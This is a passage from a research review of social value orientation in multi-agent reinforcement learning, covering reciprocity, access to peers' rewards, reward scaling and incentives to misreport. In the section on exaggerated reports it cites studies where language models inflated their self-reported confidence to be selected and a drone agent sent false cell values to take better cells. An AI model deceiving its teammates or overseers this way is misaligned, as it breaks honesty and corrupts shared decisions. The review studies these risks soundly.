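2. An agent that adapts can be exploited. A new agent trained against it learned to behave so that the adaptive agent cooperated, while the new agent took the larger share of the reward.
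3. When two of these exploitative agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

The fixed strategies alone would not have been enough, because the last step requires a second learner. Cooperation also developed between the learning agents themselves, so the experiment does not test how they would treat cooperative strangers.

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) came closer to getting reciprocity from varied social preferences. In each episode, the training program randomly divided the agents into groups whose members shared random amounts of reward. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these amounts, so an agent that couldn't tell whether its partner shared its reward had to judge by what the partner did.

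Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with no sharing and no uncertainty. They cooperated with one another and defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never appeared when the agents trained with nearly equal sharing and no uncertainty. In a three-player version, the agents could also judge a player they had never faced by watching its earlier games.

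In Madhushani and colleagues' study, each agent had one fixed angle and learned one fixed behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. Baker's agents had to play under many different preferences, so their behaviour had to depend on the situation and the partner. Baker found that reciprocity depended on agents having different information and sometimes playing against past versions of themselves, as well as on the varied preferences.

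Some language models show similar conditional behaviour. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with copies of itself and with a player that always cooperated, and defected against one that always defected. But in *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language models cooperated far less in repeated games when their co-players varied.

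### Varied partners and cooperative learners

There is good evidence, from all four games that Madhushani and colleagues used and from HarvestPatch, that different orientations produce different behaviour. But the evidence so far doesn't show that training with partners of diverse orientations generally makes an agent more cooperative. A selfish agent learns whatever increases its own reward. In the stag hunt this includes cooperating with cooperators, but in Chicken it means exploiting them.

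Melting Pot scores can't answer the question, because they measure only the tested agents' own reward. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and found that the top entries tended to score highest in tests that didn't require cooperation, while some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The prisoner's dilemma results above show the same problem, since agents scored between 0.70 and 0.78 while defecting against everyone. A better test would also record how often the agent cooperates with each kind of stranger and how much the strangers earn.

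## What an agent must know about its peers' rewards

Every SVO agent in the experiments so far learned with access to its peers' rewards. Researchers often say that such agents "know" or "observe" one another's rewards. These words can mean several things, only one of which SVO requires.

| Fact about a peer | Example in Cleanup | Does SVO use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received at a step | The peer has just got +1 | Yes, averaged over all peers |
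| Reward function | An apple is worth +1 and a hit from the beam costs 50 | No |
| Return | The peer will earn 300 points this episode | No |
| Orientation | The peer's angle is 60° | No |

The SVO formulas use only the reward a peer actually received, so an agent doesn't need to know the peer's reward function, which gives the reward for every possible situation. Knowing that function wouldn't be enough by itself either, because an agent that knows apples are worth +1 still can't tell whether a peer outside its observation window has just eaten one.

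The combined formula of Wei and colleagues uses returns. In principle, a weighted-sum agent could also learn from receiving its peers' returns only at the end of each episode, because its best policy depends only on totals. But it would have to work out which of its 1000 actions had raised those returns.

### During training, not when acting

In the experiments of McKee and colleagues, an agent's policy chooses actions from the agent's own observations, the 15 by 15 window around it. The peers' rewards enter the process elsewhere:

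1. The agents play, and the training program records what each one observed, did and earned.
2. The program computes each agent's effective reward from its own extrinsic reward and those of its peers.
3. It adjusts the policy using this effective reward.

Once training ends, the program no longer needs to compute an effective reward. The trained policy may still leave the last apple in a patch, but it does so based on what the agent observes in its window, without receiving its peers' rewards as input.

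There are two exceptions. Hughes and colleagues let their inequity-averse agents observe every player's smoothed reward at each step, so the agents' policies could use those rewards while acting. This probably makes learning easier, because the penalty depends on smoothed rewards that don't appear on the map. The other exception is an agent that keeps learning after deployment, which needs its peers' rewards for as long as it learns from them.

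### The group total is enough

Both SVO formulas use only the mean of the peers' rewards. An agent in a group of n can compute this from the group's total and its own reward:

m = (total − own) / (n − 1)

If five agents earn a total of 3 points at some step, an agent that knows this total and its own reward of 1 can calculate its peers' mean reward as (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Two of the peers may each have eaten an apple, but the agent can't tell which two from the total.

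Smoothing does not change this. Each smoothed reward is a running sum with the same rate of decay, so the mean of the smoothed rewards is the same as the smoothed mean:

ēₜ = γλ · ēₜ₋₁ + mₜ

The target-angle form can therefore also work from the group's total reward. Demir and colleagues mention an earlier method that adjusts agents' selfishness and likewise uses only this total.

The total hides individual rewards only in groups of more than two agents, since with two it reveals the peer's reward exactly. Even in larger groups, individual rewards can sometimes be worked out. If no agent can earn more than 1 point at a step and four peers together earned 4, each of them must have earned 1. Four members of a group of five could also pool their figures and subtract them from the total to find what the fifth earned.

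The rewards also have to be added up. The agents' owners could trust one program to do this, or the agents could do it themselves without revealing their individual rewards. Each pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, which one agent adds to its reward and the other subtracts from its own. The figures they publish look random, but the secret numbers cancel when the figures are added together.

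An inequity-averse agent must know its peers' individual smoothed rewards, not just the group's total. Suppose an agent in a group of three has a smoothed reward of 2. If its peers also have 2 each, it incurs no penalty. If they have 0 and 4, the total is still 6, but the penalty is α + β, or 5.05 with the strongest settings of Hughes and colleagues. The agent therefore can't calculate its penalty from the total. It doesn't need to know which peer has which reward, because the formula treats all peers alike.

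### What other methods use

Many other methods for training several agents together use much more information. The table below condenses Mohamed and colleagues' list of what each method takes from the other agents during training. Some methods train a central critic, which uses information from all the agents to estimate how much reward to expect.

| Method | Rewards | Observations and actions | Policies | Central critic |
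|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO, inequity aversion, prosocial reward | Yes | No | No | No |
| VDN, QMIX and COMA, which train a team on one reward | Team reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| MADDPG, in which agents keep separate rewards | No | Yes | Some variants | Yes |
| LOLA, in which an agent anticipates how its peer will learn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Social influence, which rewards an agent for affecting what its peers do | No | Yes | Some variants | No |
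| Self-referenced estimates | No | Yes | No | No |

The table shows what kinds of information agents need, but not how much. An SVO agent needs one number per step, however many peers it has. An agent that makes self-referenced estimates applies a model of its own reward to what its peers did, so it needs each peer's entire observation and action at every step. With the 15 by 15 window, each observation covers 225 cells of the map.

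Mohamed and colleagues argue that their agents use only information they could have obtained by watching. This is true when every agent sees the whole map. When views are limited, each agent receives windows centred on its peers, which can show places it can't see itself. An owner worried about privacy might rather contribute to a group total than hand over everything its agent sees.

### Why the reward must be extrinsic

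Both SVO formulas use the peers' extrinsic rewards, before any social preference has changed them. Using their effective rewards instead would make an agent value what its peers value, but each agent's effective reward would then depend on the others', which would depend on its own.

Suppose two agents with the same angle θ each use the other's effective reward in the weighted sum:

U₁ = r₁ · cos θ + U₂ · sin θ
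U₂ = r₂ · cos θ + U₁ · sin θ

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U₁ = (r₁ + r₂ · sin θ) / cos θ

The weight on the other agent's extrinsic reward, relative to the agent's own, is now sin θ instead of tan θ. At 45° this weight falls from 1 to 0.71, so an agent meant to value both rewards equally would favour its own.

This would change when the agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma that Madhushani and colleagues used, an agent would need an angle of 41.8°, rather than 33.7°, to cooperate with a cooperator. In Chicken, an agent cooperates with a cooperator only if the relative weight on the other's reward is at least 2. Here that weight would be sin θ, which never exceeds 1, so two such agents would not sustain mutual cooperation at any angle below 90°.

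In larger groups, the relative weight on the peers' mean reward becomes

(n − 1) · sin θ / [(n − 1)(1 − sin θ) + sin θ]

This can be higher than tan θ, because most of what an agent's peers care about is one another.

| Orientation | Extrinsic rewards, any group size | Effective rewards, two agents | Effective rewards, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.51 |
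| 60° | 1.73 | 0.87 | 2.47 |
| 75° | 3.73 | 0.97 | 3.51 |
| Approaching 90° | No limit | 1 | 4 |

With effective rewards, the same angle would make an agent in a pair less altruistic than intended. In a group of five, it would make the agent more altruistic than intended below about 74° and less altruistic above that.

At 90° the calculation has no unique solution, because both equations reduce to U₁ = U₂ and the extrinsic rewards disappear. As the angle approaches 90°, the effective rewards become very large, because dividing by cos θ multiplies them by 5.8 at 80° and by 57 at 89°. Each agent's reward adds to the other's, which adds to its own again, and these repeated additions shrink more slowly as the angle grows.

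Economists have studied this problem for people who care about one another's happiness. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asked when these interdependent utilities give each person a single, well-defined preference over who gets what, and used dominant-diagonal matrices to analyse the well-behaved cases. In the simplest case, the weights each person puts on others' utilities must add up to less than 1. For the weighted sum, these weights add up to sin θ, so the condition holds at every angle below 90°.

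The plain prosocial reward, r + α · m, is less safe. With effective rewards and α = 1, each agent would have to be better off than the other by its own extrinsic reward, which is impossible if both earn something. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give this example, which they take from David Pearce. They also show what happens if each agent adds *twice* the other's utility to its own reward. The equations then have the solution

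U₁ = −(r₁ + 2r₂) / 3

and any increase in either agent's reward would make both of them worse off. With extrinsic rewards, α = 2 is simply an angle of 63.4°.

Ray and Vohra also prove that if agents affect one another only through their utilities, and the system is well behaved, no equilibrium can be improved for one agent without making another worse off. But a defector in a prisoner's dilemma changes the other player's payoff directly. Ray and Vohra show that the dilemma fits their framework only if the system stops being well behaved or utilities jump abruptly. Switching to effective rewards would therefore not solve every social dilemma.

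Using extrinsic rewards avoids these problems and reveals less, because peers don't have to disclose their orientations. Extrinsic rewards are also closer to what psychologists measure, since a participant in the slider test sees how many points the other person will receive but not how much that person will enjoy them.

### Not knowing what peers care about

Agents may even cooperate more readily when they are unsure of their peers' preferences. In the experiments where Baker mixed agents' rewards at random, each agent saw noisy values for the sharing weights, along with how noisy those values were. The training program still computed each agent's reward from the true rewards and weights. The noise level varied independently between agents and between relationships, so one agent might know that it shared rewards with a partner while the partner had little idea.

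Baker reasoned that uncertainty makes agents pay attention to each other's behaviour, just as team members have to follow the lead of the only one who knows the task. Baker also cites a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, rational players always defect if they know everything about each other, but they often cooperate if they are unsure of each other's strategy or payoffs.

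In the two-player dilemma, agents learned to cooperate sooner when the maximum noise was higher. In the three-player version, agents trained without noise never learned to reciprocate.

Noise also helped agents form teams in two games. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents can choose a partner at every step. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each, while an agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 and the one it chose gets 1. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing, but Baker's agents formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the episode, and did so more reliably with more noise. In Oasis, three agents compete for food that can support only two. After training with the most noise, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two cooperated to keep it away from the food.

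The agents were still far from perfect. In Oasis, agents that Baker put on fixed teams controlled the food better than agents that had to form their own. In another test, an agent played with a cooperative partner, watched that partner play an agent that always defected, and then played both. At best, it cooperated with its old partner 60% more than with the defector, and it learned to tell them apart only if it had often trained against past versions of its opponents.

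Baker also reports, without giving figures, that agents generally did better in tests when told that their information was very noisy, even though it was exact.

These results concern uncertainty about who cares about whom. The agents always learned from exact rewards, so the experiments don't show that agents can manage with noisy versions of their peers' rewards, or without those rewards at all.

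### Does more information about others help?

Two studies from 2026 found that giving selfish learners more information about others can reduce cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents that chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw its opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions, and in half the settings it also saw the opponent's ID number.

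When agents saw one past action and their partner's identity, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation, significantly less than in any other setting. With 5 or 10 past actions, more than 50% did, and seeing the identity no longer made a significant difference. Son and colleagues explain that identities help defectors find partners that always cooperate and avoid those that retaliate.

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 agents on a grid and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Each agent saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours on the grid, and with four in a network where a few agents had many connections. Agents with one neighbour almost always defected, while those with twelve kept switching between cooperation and defection without settling on a policy.

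Ku and colleagues interpret the number of neighbours as a measure of how much information an agent has, but agents also played against every neighbour they observed, so a larger neighbourhood changed the game as well as the information. The effect of identity in the other study is easier to interpret because agents with and without it played the same game.

Neither study gave agents their peers' rewards. Both added other information to the observations of selfish agents, which used it to earn more for themselves. In SVO, by contrast, information about peers changes the reward an agent learns from. The two studies are a reason not to assume that more information always helps, but we can't infer from them what would happen if SVO agents knew more or less about their peers' rewards.

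### The privacy objection

Several researchers object that SVO relies on information that agents would not normally have. The full argument against using SVO outside simulation has three premises:

1. SVO agents need their peers' reward signals.
2. Outside simulation, those signals are private.
3. Nothing else can take their place.

*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that SVO assumes real-time access to peers' rewards during learning. It calls this undesirable because designers may want to change an agent's reward function without others noticing, or may be unable to share it. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) says that such methods require agents to read one another's reward functions directly, and that this may be impractical in realistic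 games. Demir and colleagues similarly say that other agents' rewards and actions are often inaccessible, for example when trained agents are acting.

Mohamed and colleagues make the strongest case that prosocial agents depend on a signal, their peers' rewards, that "exists in simulation but rarely outside it". They describe a reward as an agent's private signal of how good an experience was, and point out that carmakers have no reason to tell one another what their self-driving cars are trying to achieve.

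All four groups propose ways to do without this information, so they accept something like the first two premises and reject the third.

SVO agents need information about their peers' rewards, but less than some of these descriptions suggest. Li and colleagues are right that the need arises during learning. Kong and colleagues overstate it by referring to reward functions, since a designer can report the rewards while keeping the function secret. Demir and colleagues' concern about trained agents applies to inequity-averse agents that observe smoothed rewards, but not to an SVO policy that acts on its own observations. In their experiments, methods that used local feedback performed about as well as those with global information, which suggests that agents don't need reward information from every peer.

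Whether rewards are private depends on who trains the agents. If one company trains a fleet of delivery robots, it writes their reward functions and can read every reward. A developer can also train an agent with simulated peers, whose rewards the developer can read, and then use the finished policy among strangers. The policy does not need the strangers' rewards, but it may fail if they behave differently from the simulated peers.

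This reply weakens the case for SVO, though. A designer who can read every agent's reward can also train them all on the group's total reward, and in the open version of Harvest, Guo and colleagues got a much higher return that way than with altruistic SVO agents. Such a designer needs another reason to choose SVO, perhaps to produce agents with a range of behaviours.

The objection is strongest when agents have different owners and continue to learn while they interact. The owners might agree to report their rewards individually or contribute them to a published total, but they would have an incentive to lie. Weighted-sum agents respond to how much their actions change a peer's reported reward, so an owner who reports 10 points per apple instead of 1 gets ten times the weight in their decisions. Agents with a target angle of 45° respond to how rewards are split, so an owner gains by reporting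 too little. Publishing only the total makes either lie harder to detect.

People are a harder case because they have no numerical reward to report. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, nobody can see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. But SVO needs only some measure of the outcome, and outcomes such as money received or minutes saved are sometimes visible. The designer still has to decide which outcomes count.

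The third premise is the weakest. An agent might judge its peers' outcomes with a model of its own reward, infer their rewards from their behaviour, or receive a share of those rewards directly. Mohamed and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in Escape Room, Cleanup and Commons Harvest without seeing a peer's reward, so a substitute for that information can be enough, at least where all agents earn rewards for the same events.

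## Comparing rewards measured on different scales

An agent that can read every peer's reward may still misjudge how well its peers are doing, because the rewards may be in different units. Suppose a designer multiplies the second player's rewards by ten in the prisoner's dilemma that Madhushani and colleagues used. A selfish second player still defects, because defecting gives it 50 instead of 30 against a cooperator and 10 instead of 0 against a defector. But the weighted-sum form's answers change for both players.

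| Minimum angle for cooperating with | Same units | First player, after the change | Second player, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator | 33.7° | 3.8° | 81.5° |
| A defector | 14.0° | 1.4° | 68.2° |

A first player at 10° used to defect every time and now cooperates every time. A second player at 60° does the reverse.

The target-angle form has the same problem. If five agents each eat one apple and get 1 point for it, every reward angle is 45°. If one agent gets 10 points for its apple instead, the mean reward of the other agents' peers rises to 3.25, and their angles rise to 72.9°. Each of them then appears to be far behind its peers, although all five ate the same amount.

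### Units and zero points

In utility theory, a person's choices between gambles determine their utility scale except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. Similarly, multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, or adding the same amount at every step of a fixed-length episode, doesn't change which policy is best.

The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparing people's gains in utility from comparing their levels of utility. Someone who gives a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most is comparing gains. Adding up utilities requires only comparable gains, so everyone's utility must have the same unit but need not have the same zero. A rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparable levels.

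The weighted-sum form therefore needs a common unit, while the target-angle form also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 2 points to every agent's reward in every outcome doesn't change how the weighted sum ranks outcomes, but it turns the split (3, 1) into (5, 3), which raises the reward angle from 18.4° to 31.0°.

### Unequal pay in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues tested agents whose rewards differ in scale. In one version of Harvest, five agents got 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. In Coins, one agent got 0.5 per coin and a penalty of 1 for each coin it lost to the other agent, whose reward and penalty were 1.5 and 3. Each agent's rewards were the ordinary ones multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5, so only the unit changed.

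Two other versions gave agents different abilities. In Harvest, five of the ten agents had a wider beam. An agent hit by a beam is removed for 25 steps. In Coins, when one of the two agents took the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps.

All the SVO agents had a target of 45°. In Harvest with unequal rewards per apple, such agents miss the target even when everyone eats the same number of apples. A low-reward agent's reward angle is then 64.7° and a high-reward agent's is 32.2°. The low-reward agent can reach 45° by eating about twice as much as its peers, or by stopping them from eating. Stopping a high-reward peer reduces the peers' mean reward three times as much as stopping a low-reward one.

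The agents seem to have learned this. Both types used the beam about equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-paid agents were targeting high-paid ones to narrow the gap. They infer this from the averages and don't report who hit whom, but their conclusion fits the formula.

Inequity aversion failed differently. The low-reward agents were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Standing still widens the gap, so this looks more like a failure of learning than a sensible response to the penalty.

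### Three corrections

Demir and colleagues first rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own observed range:

scaled reward = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever either prisoner chooses. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

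| | Original payoffs | Scaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The first prisoner's payoffs run from −3 to 0, so −1 becomes (−1 + 3)/3 = 0.67. The second's run from −8 to −5, so −6 also becomes 0.67. If the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the original numbers make the first look 2 years better off, even though the second is exploiting them. After scaling, the first has 0 and the second has 1. Both ranges are 3 years wide, so scaling corrects only a difference in zero points here, while the experiments with unequal pay also test a difference in units.

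The second change multiplies each agent's social penalty by an agent-specific weight, so that agents with more influence over the environment have a stronger incentive to be prosocial. Demir and colleagues set these weights in advance.

The third change replaces global information with local exchange. At each step:

1. For each peer outside its view, an agent looks among the agents it can see for the one with the most recent estimate of that peer's scaled reward. It copies the estimate and its date.
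2. The agent updates its own smoothed reward and range.
3. It reads the current scaled reward of each peer it can see.

If agent A can see B but not C, and B saw C four steps ago, A can use B's four-step-old estimate for C. In Harvest, where each agent sees an 11 by 11 window, the average age of the estimates soon became low.

### Results of the corrected methods

Demir and colleagues ran ten trials of each method. The table summarizes their results, with the original method before the semicolon and the corrected one after it.

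| Game | Inequity aversion | SVO with a target of 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal pay | Some cooperation; both agents took only their own coins | Slightly better than selfish agents; mostly own coins and higher returns |
| Harvest, unequal pay | Low-paid agents stopped moving; both types harvested, with less use of the beam | High-paid agents removed more often; no such difference, and apples lasted longer |
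| Coins, unequal effect on new coins | Better than selfish agents; full cooperation much sooner | Some cooperation; more cooperation |
| Harvest, unequal beams | Higher returns than selfish agents but a wide gap between types; fewer attacks and no gap | A gap between types; more similar behaviour |

The corrected methods did better in all four games. But Demir and colleagues always tested the three changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. No method combined the scaling and weights with global information, so the experiments don't measure what is lost by using local exchange instead. In Coins, nothing is lost because each agent sees the whole grid.

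The SVO weights are particularly hard to interpret. The scaling applies only to the comparison with peers, and the agent's own reward stays in its original unit. With equal weights, the same penalty would equal three times as many coins for a low-paid agent as for a high-paid one. In Coins with unequal pay, the low-paid agent had a weight of 2 and the high-paid agent had a weight of 6, which exactly cancels this difference. These weights look more like a second correction of units than a measure of influence. In the other version of Coins, the agent that could change which coins appeared had a weight of 1.5 and the ordinary agent had 4.5, which is the opposite of what the principle about influence suggests.

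The weights also made the SVO penalty in Coins 1.5 to 6 times as strong as in the original method, which may explain some of the improvement there. In Harvest the weights were only 1 and 1.5, so this is less of a concern.

### What range scaling assumes

Range scaling removes the effect of an arbitrary unit. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten also multiplies its highest and lowest smoothed rewards by ten, so the factor cancels. But range scaling also treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for every agent. If one delivery robot can delay its customer by at most a minute and another by at most an hour, a 30-second delay for the first customer counts the same as a 30-minute delay for the second.

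Philosophers and economists have debated the same rule for people. Daniel Hausman argued that if preferences have a bounded scale, the only correct way to compare how well they are satisfied is to set each person's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0. According to *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an online summary of the argument, Hausman also doubted that everyday comparisons of welfare work this way.

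Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, treat the choice as more open. They call people's utilities comparable when those utilities share a unit, such as one extra unit of a good that raises everyone's utility by the same amount. For preferences over gambles, adding range-scaled utilities, adding ordinary utilities and multiplying people's gains are all consistent methods. These methods use different common units and can rank the same outcomes differently, so choosing between them requires a further economic or ethical reason.

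The scaling can also hide real inequality. If 0.5 and 1.5 are two ways of writing the value of an apple, agents that eat equally are equally well off, and the correction is right. If the rewards are money, one agent earns three times as much as the other, and the correction makes both agents ignore the difference. We can't tell which reading is right from the agents' behaviour, because a selfish agent would act the same way in both cases. Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, but a progressive tax depends on measuring everyone's income in the same currency.

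Another difficulty is that the range depends on outcomes that may not matter to the current choice. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes an objection, going back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, that adding or removing an option that is worse for everyone can change a comparison based on 0-to-1 scales. Learning agents could run into this problem by accident. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward has varied between 0 and 3, and then one hit from the punishment beam in Cleanup takes it to −50. On the new scale, 0 becomes 0.94 and 3 remains 1, so the difference between eating nothing and eating well shrinks from 1 to 0.06.

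An observed range may also understate the reward an agent could get. If stronger agents have always kept a peer away from the apples, its highest smoothed reward may be 1. When it reaches 1 again, its scaled reward equals that of an agent at its own maximum of 10.

In the local version, agents still read the scaled rewards of visible peers. They also pass named estimates to one another, which reveals more about individuals than SVO requires. Each agent could instead scale its own reward and add it to a group total.

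### Exaggerated reports

Owners can gain by overstating rewards to weighted-sum agents and understating them to agents with a target of 45°. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes the same problem in dividing goods, where people can gain by overstating their values if the rule maximises the total and by understating them if it helps the worst-off. Scaling everyone's values to a common total prevents both, but agents can still misreport how much they value one item relative to another. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) considers a rule that gives each item to whoever reports the highest scaled value. An agent can raise its scaled value for one item by lowering it for another, though this may leave the agent worse off if it knows nothing about the other reports.

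Range scaling also limits how far an agent can misreport its reward, but doesn't prevent misreporting. In Demir and colleagues' scheme, an agent can't report more than 1 or less than 0, but it could report 0 all the time, and peers with a target of 45° would treat it as permanently deprived.

There seem to be no direct tests of false reward reports among SVO agents, but related experiments suggest that false reporting is a real risk. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, asked language models to report how confident they were in their own contributions. When the reports decided which two of six agents the system selected, the models raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of those that could gain a place by exaggerating, 95.8% exaggerated enough to do so. A score that rewarded accuracy reduced the average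 increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still exaggerated enough to gain a place.

Agents that pass on information about others can distort it too. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones exploring a grid. Only one drone could see the value of each cell, and it had to report the values to the other. Its instructions put the team's score first and its own second, yet 72 of its 128 reports were false. It often reported cells worth 2 as worth 1 and cells worth 1 as worth 2, then took the better cells itself.

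The closest case among reinforcement learners is in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021), which studied agents that keep their rewards private but repeatedly average their estimates of the team's reward. The paper proved that if one agent sends out its estimate and ignores everyone else's, all the estimates converge to that agent's own reward, even though no false rewards are involved. In a simulation with five agents, only the agent that ignored the others reached its goal.

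As a defence, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) has agents discard the most extreme values they receive. But if agents use different units, such a filter could also discard an honest report.

Payments offer another solution. In the mechanism that *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) adapts to reinforcement learning, a central planner chooses the policy with the highest reported total reward and charges each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total. Suppose one agent values its preferred policy at 3 and another values a different policy at 4. If the first claims a value of 10, its policy is chosen, but it pays 4 for something worth 3 to it. Truthful reporting is always an agent's best strategy. Payments also put rewards on a common scale, because every agent has to express its rewards in the currency it pays with.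 Zhou and colleagues combine a similar charge with random checks on whether agents' contributions were correct. Such checks can't verify reported rewards, because no record of a selfish agent's behaviour would show whether an apple was really worth 10 points to it.

Without payments, removing the incentive to lie about preferences can greatly reduce how well a policy serves the group. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses policies trained on the preferences of several people. With one existing method, a single person who overstates a preference can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. However, the paper proves that any method under which nobody can gain by lying may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total for k people. Its own method, which takes the median of people's estimated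 preferences, comes close to removing the incentive to lie, but only under extra assumptions about the available policies.

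## Judging peers' outcomes by one's own reward model

False reports can't mislead agents that don't rely on reports. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that never receive their peers' rewards. Each agent learns which events bring it reward, observes what happened to a peer, and estimates the reward it would have received in the peer's place. This estimate replaces the peer's reward in SVO or another social preference. The study is the most direct test so far of whether social preferences need access to peers' rewards.

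### From a peer's experience to an estimated reward

A transition consists of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. During training, every agent receives the transitions of all its peers, but only its own reward. It then does the following:

1. It trains a small neural network on its own transitions to predict the rewards it received.
2. It applies this reward model to each peer's transitions. If it has learned that eating an apple brings +1, it estimates a reward of 1 whenever a peer eats one.
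3. It keeps a smoothed sum of the estimates for each peer.
4. It puts these sums into the usual formula for SVO, or for another social preference, in place of the peers' true smoothed rewards.

Every observation is centred on the agent that made it, so a reward model trained from one agent's position also works from another's. An agent that only cleans could forget how to recognise an apple reward, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded transitions and keeps training on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the reward model is still inaccurate.

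In Cleanup, the estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99. The agents could recover nearly all the information in the reward signal without receiving it.

### Crediting peers with future rewards

Smoothed rewards make an agent that has just cleaned the river seem badly off. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested a look-ahead, which adds what the peer can expect to earn next:

x = e + w · γ · V(o′)

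Here e is the peer's smoothed estimated reward, o′ is the peer's next observation, and V is the agent's own estimate of future reward. Applied to o′, V gives the reward the agent itself would expect to earn from the peer's position. The factor w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) puts past and future rewards on the same scale. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a peer that steadily earns 0.3 points per step has a smoothed reward of about 2.75 and expected future rewards of about 30. Multiplying 30 by w also gives about 2.75.

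### Two places to use the estimates

Mohamed and colleagues tried using the estimates in two parts of the learning process. The simpler option is to add the social preference to the agent's reward, as in earlier work.

The alternative leaves the reward unchanged and modifies the policy update, which normally depends only on how much better or worse the agent itself did than expected. The agent also scores each peer by how much better or worse the peer did than expected, using its own reward model and expectations. If it would expect 2 points from a peer's position and the peer gets 10, the peer's score is about +8. The agent adds a share of its peers' mean score to its own, so if it had just pulled the lever that let the peer out, it becomes more likely to pull it again.

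For SVO, the combined score is

(1 + α · cos θ) · own score + α · sin θ · peers' mean score

where α is the strength of the preference. The weight on peers, relative to the agent's own, is α · sin θ / (1 + α · cos θ). It rises with α but never exceeds tan θ. At 60°, it is 0.58 for α = 1 and 1.24 for α = 5, and it can't go above 1.73. The same cap applies when SVO enters the reward, because the agent's own reward counts twice there too.

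Mohamed and colleagues also tested pure benevolence, which adds only the peers' mean reward or score to the agent's own. Under their formulas, this is the same as SVO at 90°, its largest angle, where the cap disappears. The benevolence results below therefore also apply to SVO at that angle.

### Results for SVO

Escape Room had five agents, and three had to pull the lever in the same step. The best possible total was 17 points per episode, with two agents getting 10 each and three losing 1 each. Cleanup had five agents and Commons Harvest had seven. All agents saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each method on three random seeds, then retrained it on eight new ones. The table gives the average collective return, without the look-ahead.

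| Game | Selfish | SVO with true rewards | SVO with estimates in the reward | SVO with estimates in the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | −0.3 | 14.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Cleanup | 248 | 1,405 | 1,357 | 1,205 |
| Commons Harvest | 211 | 744 | 280 | 213 |

In Cleanup, agents did almost as well with estimates of their peers' rewards as with the true rewards, but in Commons Harvest they lost most of the benefit. The 280 they still reached there may not come from concern for others at all, since a control group with an angle of 0°, which ignored its peers, reached 302.

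In Escape Room, adding the look-ahead raised the reward version's score from zero to about half the optimum. Without the look-ahead, agents that never pulled the lever never reached an open door, so their reward models had no rewards to learn from and the social preference had no effect. Tuning had also selected a weak social preference for this version because it was enough on the three tuning seeds, but a stronger one might have done better on the other eight.

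The cap on tan θ, to which Mohamed and colleagues attribute the policy-update version's low score, is probably not the whole explanation. The agents with true rewards had an angle of 45°, which keeps the relative weight on peers below 1, yet they did much better than the policy-update agents with a weight of 1.24. The two weights aren't strictly comparable, because the policy update first puts all scores on a standard scale.

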